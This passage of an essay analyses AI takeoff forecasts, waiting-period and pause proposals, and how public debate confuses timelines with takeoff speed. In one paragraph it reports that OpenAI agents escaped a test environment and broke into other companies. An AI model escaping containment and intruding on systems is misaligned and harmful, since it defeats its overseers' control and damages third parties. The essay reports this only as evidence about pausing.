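His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses its five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

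The wait would mainly delay E. The wait matters little while people do most of the research and much more once AI does, so most of the delay should fall within the takeoff. If transformative AI is still some way off, the wait would also delay S a little.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new frontier model would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because developers have to wait again for each new frontier model. But it is much shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

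If all 126 days fall within the takeoff, they are worth about four months of ordinary preparation when w is 1, and almost three and a half years when w is 10. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not provide that much time. Their two results also suggest diminishing returns, since each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days in the short version and 2.1 in the long one. At the lower ratio, delaying superintelligence by one year would require waiting nearly six months per model.

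The estimate measures only how much time the wait adds, but the value of the wait also depends on what people do with the new AI model before using it for research. At the fastest rate in Bostrom's model, studying a finished system for 60 days would remove about 18% of the remaining risk, and 14 days would remove less than 5%. Such study would matter most for the last AI model before superintelligence, which developers may not recognise as the last.

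### Stopping now or relying on a later pause

Häggström thinks the right response to this uncertainty is to stop, not slow down. He compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would leave the driver in danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the November essay, Häggström (2026) said that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumed six more generations of Anthropic's models after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found.

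Uncertainty about when takeoff will begin is a good argument against planning a pause for the last possible moment. A late pause is valuable only if people can tell when to start it, and the most valuable months in Bostrom's model may begin without anyone recognising them. But it doesn't follow that people should stop AI development today, because some of the uncertainty may be resolved only when researchers can study more capable systems.

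Lifland's case for stopping now rests more on politics. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

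Lifland's pause would delay both S and E if transformative AI is still to come, and only E if it is already here. An agreement after the pause could lengthen the takeoff by years, as his group's Plan A would. Rodriguez and Cox report that the long pause in that plan could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. They also report the view that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. That view casts doubt on Bostrom's assumption that the first 3.6 months of a pause would remove almost a third of the risk.

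Anyone proposing a late pause has to explain why developers would keep to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. The temptation to continue probably grows during the takeoff, when a few months' lead may bring much more money and power than it does now.

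Some evidence suggests, however, that a leading company can stop in the middle of a race after a frightening incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden its defences. But stopping after a security breach is much easier than holding back a finished system for a year while competitors catch up.

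A company in the lead can pause alone until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself, but he puts current leads at a few months, which would cover the first part of his pause but not the following year. On his assumptions, even a pause that short would be valuable, since the first 3.6 months remove as much risk as seven years of earlier work at 5% a year. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

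The chance that a late pause fails lowers its expected value. Suppose a one-year pause now would certainly hold and cost nothing later, while a one-year pause during the takeoff would hold with probability q. The later pause is worth more on average if

q · w > 1

A chance of just over 10% is enough if w is 10, but it has to be above 50% if w is 2. However, people who rely on the late pause may end up with no pause at all, an important difference that the average doesn't show.

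An early pause can also affect a later one. If stopping now leads to an agreement with China, as Lifland hopes, it raises q, which could matter more than the extra year. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people conclude it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it would do more good.

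## Where public debate has confused timelines with takeoff speed

A government that plans to pause AI development late needs to know when the takeoff will start and how long it will last. Much of what it hears will come from people who use the same words, such as "slow", for both.

### The word "slow"

Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that the word "slow" misleads people, because the takeoff that researchers call slow may well be over sooner. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. He thought Christiano had popularised the term, and Christiano happened to expect a takeoff that was both smooth and late, so his readers had little reason to distinguish smoothness from lateness.

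Arnold weakly expected a smooth takeoff to finish earlier than a sharp one, because AI would help build better AI throughout a smooth takeoff, while nobody would seriously use it for that until near the end of a sharp one. This claim is about the end date, and it assumes both takeoffs require the same research. In the six-step example, the slow takeoff reaches superintelligence a year before the fast one. If both takeoffs start on the same date instead, the slow one finishes later. One reader objected that a smooth takeoff could take longer if small advances brought no compounding gains until a late stage.

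Arnold confuses timelines with takeoff speed in his own explanation. In a parenthesis, he equates the calendar length of a takeoff with what people now call short and long timelines.

He wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or failing that "soft" and "hard". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they have too many syllables for people to keep using them. He worried most about policymakers who were just starting to follow AI, and offered to bet that the old terms would have real consequences.

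One reader defended the old terms, "slow" and "fast" takeoff, arguing that speed means the steepness of the curve. Someone who drives from Los Angeles to New York on Monday arrives before someone who flies on Friday, but nobody would call the flight slower. Another reader replied that it depends on the question. If a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, telling them that the slowest flight lands at two and the fastest at five will only confuse them.

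The first reader then compared takeoff speed to taking an ice cream cake to a party, where the length of the journey matters more than the time of arrival. But he accepted that in a conversation about how soon AI will come, people will hear "fast" as "soon", and he eventually agreed that the terminology was bad. The cake comparison is good for thinking about how quickly institutions would have to react once takeoff begins, but it doesn't help with how much time is left before superintelligence, which also depends on when takeoff begins.

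The replacements have problems too. "Smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all sound as if ordinary people would have time to keep track of events, but a smooth takeoff might not allow that. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" describe duration directly but are easy to confuse with long and short timelines. Arnold said he might have accepted them if "takeoff" and "timelines" didn't both have two syllables and start with a T. One commenter wanted terms for whether AI improves as part of the wider economy or inside a closed process of self-improvement, but Arnold found these too committed to one theory of how a takeoff would work.

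Another commenter objected to every pair on the list because a choice between two words carries too little information to describe a takeoff. He prefers to name a start point and an end point and estimate the years between them, which takes a few more words but lets other people check whether they agree. A suggestion in the discussion of Arnold's post partly addresses his objection by using one pair of words for the takeoff (rapid or gradual) and another for its onset (soon or late). Those four words would prevent most confusion between the start date and the duration, although two people could still mean different things by "onset".

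### The exchange over o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which was much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming. One commentator told machine-learning researchers on Twitter that it was time they learned what takeoff speeds meant. He quoted Christiano's test, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and said the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff.

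Kokotajlo replied that he still expected a fast takeoff by that definition, and that recent progress had made him more confident. He thought world output would double in a year or less once superintelligence existed. For the takeoff to count as slow, weaker systems would have to be widely used for long enough beforehand to double the economy. If superintelligence was only a few years away, there was little time for that.

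The arithmetic supports him, because each year of delay lowers the growth rate that a slow takeoff requires and so makes one more plausible. In his scenario with human-level AI in 2030, fast growth had only two years to complete the four-year doubling, so it had to reach 37% a year. With three years, 25% a year would be enough, and with four years, 19% would be.

The commentator was looking at how AI was improving and left open when superintelligence would arrive. Kokotajlo moved the arrival of superintelligence earlier and held fixed the time businesses need to put AI to use. The commentator's claim then amounts to saying that AI is improving without a sudden jump, and Kokotajlo's to saying that the world economy will not have doubled by the time superintelligence arrives. Both could be true, and neither is about the number of years between transformative AI and superintelligence. Kokotajlo's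 inference works because Christiano's test measures economic output, which takes time to respond to AI. If takeoff is measured by what AI can do, an earlier arrival date for superintelligence would not be enough to show that takeoff is short.

Someone else in the discussion thought the case was right on the boundary. He used Nvidia's market value as a very rough stand-in for the wealth AI adds to the world. If that value kept doubling or tripling every year, a four-year doubling of output would just finish before the first one-year doubling. If the value quadrupled every year, it would not. He suspected his figures were wrong. He also thought a fast takeoff might never show up in GDP, because the statistic would be obsolete before anyone collected the data.

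Another reader concluded from o3 that it is much easier to build an AI that excels at programming and mathematics than one that can do everything. Such a system could speed up AI research until it reached superintelligence, and acquire the missing abilities afterwards. If so, Kokotajlo's case is stronger, since an AI that is useful mainly to AI companies won't double the world economy before superintelligence arrives.

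The commentator's claim depends heavily on the words "early stages". A commenter in a later debate pointed out that nobody had yet seen either of the doublings in Christiano's definition, or even a discernible effect of AI on world GDP. By that definition the takeoff had not started, so people had had little chance to observe whether it was slow. Steady progress before a takeoff is some evidence about what will follow, but someone who expects a threshold can accept that progress has been steady and still expect a fast takeoff.

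### When agreement about AGI hides a disagreement

Ten years ago, people arguing about the danger of AI often disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Cotra recalls on Planned Obsolescence that they used to debate whether it was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Now even people who are still fairly sceptical of the danger may expect AGI in ten years, or five, or "negative two months".

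Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI very soon also expect a very slow takeoff, or none. Some expect AGI to be just the next invention that keeps the richest economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps adds half a percentage point. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would double an economy in 28 years instead of 35, which nobody would call a takeoff. Others expect AGI to be more like the arrival of an alien species far more advanced than humanity.

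In an interview with Wiblin in October 2025, she said that people's opinions about the danger of AI closely track how much they expect it to speed up scientific and technical progress. According to the interview's summary, experts disagree about AI's impact by a factor of 1,000. Two people could agree on the exact date of AGI while one expects science to continue at its old pace afterward and the other expects it to go 1,000 times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into about five weeks.

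"I have short timelines too, and I'm not worried" is a statement about when takeoff starts, and listeners are likely to fill in their own expectations about how fast it goes. Suppose two people both put AGI two years away, but one expects superintelligence two years after that and the other forty. Their forecasts for superintelligence are four years and 42 years away, and most of their disagreement is about the period between those dates. This difference affects whether they fear that AI could design a plague and then keep itself running without people, and whether they see the point of slowing down. Cotra would gladly slow down if that gave the world a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

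Her diagnosis is a suspicion, and she offers no survey to support it. It also can't apply to everyone who is unworried, because someone might expect a very fast takeoff and still be calm, perhaps because they think alignment is easy. But it suggests asking an unworried person what they expect in the five years after AGI. The answer will usually show whether you disagree about dates, takeoff or something else.

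### Sacks on "rapid take-off"

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. His post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), described those narratives as predicting a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks instead saw the leading models scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models beginning to specialise. He argued that the overtaking "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off."

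That last statement is reasonable. If a company had already begun a runaway takeoff, its competitors probably could not have overtaken it a few months later. But this implies only that no company had begun one by August 2025. Sacks took evidence that the takeoff hadn't started and drew a conclusion about how fast it would be. His phrase "take-off to AGI" makes this easier to miss because it puts the takeoff before AGI, while the people he was criticising mostly worry about what happens afterwards.

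In the running example, the fast takeoff with the same end date starts after three years, and until then people in that world might see exactly what Sacks described. Kokotajlo, who expects a fast takeoff, said in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

Sacks's evidence also concerns how many companies are near the front, not how long the takeoff lasts. Five companies could all go from AGI to superintelligence in the same year. Close competition does count against the scenario in which one project pulls far ahead of the rest, which Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disputed. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) treated that as the main message of the post, and also quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Fortune (2025) listed today's rivalry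 first among his reasons for optimism. His argument was that no AI had pulled away from its competitors so far, and this will stay true if the period after AGI resembles the period before it.

### Later dates in the press

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AI timeline. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" because AI would take longer to learn to program by itself, and so to speed up its own development. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the same reason.

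The headlines are about when the takeoff ends, but the reason given is about when it starts. A delay at the start delays the end equally only if the takeoff stays about the same length. Neither article calls the takeoff slower, so it would be unfair to say that they confuse timelines with takeoff speed, but both treat a delay at the start as a delay to the whole forecast.

The forecasters complained about other things in the coverage. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three misunderstandings in articles by the Guardian and others. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the year it had once considered most likely with a new median, the date by which it gives a 50% chance. Some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, whose own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The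 group wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) probably added to the confusion between timelines and takeoff speed. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland thinks the name led many people to concentrate on the date. The group considers the takeoff at least as important to forecast as the date, but says it gets far less attention.

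The new model also forecast a longer median takeoff than the model behind *AI 2027*, although it still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Lifland put the automation of coding a year and a half later than the new model did, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. But he thought the model's takeoff was too slow, because it left out AI's help with chip research and the automation of the wider economy, so he put AI that matches top experts at nearly everything a year and a half earlier than the model did. His two dates were therefore three years closer together than the model's, which means he expected a faster takeoff even though he expected coding to be automated later.

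eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) drew a practical conclusion in its headline. If a later start comes with a takeoff of the same length, there is indeed more time. If the start moves two years later but the takeoff becomes a year shorter, the change in preparation is 2 − w, which is a loss when a year during the takeoff is worth more than two ordinary years. On the group's forecasts the takeoff had become longer, not shorter, so the headline was right that more time was left than *AI 2027* suggested.

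The AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. If the new model was right, most of the years added to the forecast corrected an earlier underestimate and did not result from anything AI companies did in 2025.

### Subtracting one median from another

Readers can misjudge the length of a takeoff if they calculate it from published forecast dates. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said his median date for the automation of coding was three years before his median date for AI that dominates top experts, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Subtracting the dates makes that part of the takeoff look more than twice as long as he expects.

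Subtracting the median start date from the median end date can overstate the median length of a takeoff, because both the wait before takeoff and the takeoff itself have a small chance of lasting very long. Suppose the takeoff is equally likely to start in one, two or four years, and equally likely to last one, two or five years, whatever the start date. The nine equally likely combinations end in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 years. The median end date is five years away and the median start date is two years away, which suggests a three-year takeoff, but the median takeoff lasts two years. A reader who wants the duration has to find the forecaster's estimate of it.

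### Two forecasts that keep the quantities apart

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario had a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting about a year later than in the scenario and lasting about a year and a half instead of one.

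Here the same slowdown makes the takeoff both later and longer because, as they explain, the calculation stretches everything by the same factor. They add that it leaves out the slower growth they expect in computing power and staff. By July 2026 their estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%. The same calculation then gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The forecasts changed again in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless somebody deliberately slows AI down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone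 than on the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's findings bear on the first of these milestones but not on the step from the first to the second. People with long timelines often think that step will be slow for reasons outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. They would have no reason to change their minds if an AI company quickly automated its own research.

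Tadepalli is right that the evidence bears on the second milestone only if we assume that an AI good enough to automate AI research will soon learn everything else. Someone who accepts this assumption should expect both milestones earlier, while someone who doesn't can move only the first, which makes the takeoff longer. He is less careful about the end point, summing up the forecast as superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project reserves that word for AI that is much better than the best people, and it gave only roughly even odds on the weaker milestone.

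### What to ask about a forecast

A claim about takeoff can be true on one reading and false on another unless it specifies which milestones it uses, what date it counts from, and what it assumes will stay the same.

When a forecast is given as a number of years, it is easy to overlook the date from which the years are counted. "AGI in three years" in December 2025 and "AGI in two years" in December 2026 both predict AGI in December 2028, but a headline writer could present the second as a sign that AI is speeding up. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over the word "sooner" partly because one counted forward from the present and the other counted back from superintelligence.

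Suppose we learn that transformative AI will arrive after three years instead of the expected two. In the running example's slow takeoff, that could mean at least three different things.

| What stays the same | S | D | E | Preparation | Preparation if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Forecast before the news) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2w | 22 |
| The end date | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 + w | 13 |
| The length of the takeoff | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 + 2w | 23 |
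| The ratio of D to S | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3w | 33 |

The start date is the same in the last three rows, so a report that gives only the new start date fits all of them. For someone who highly values time during the takeoff, the delay could be very good or very bad news. To tell which, they need to know what the forecaster now expects to happen after the third year.
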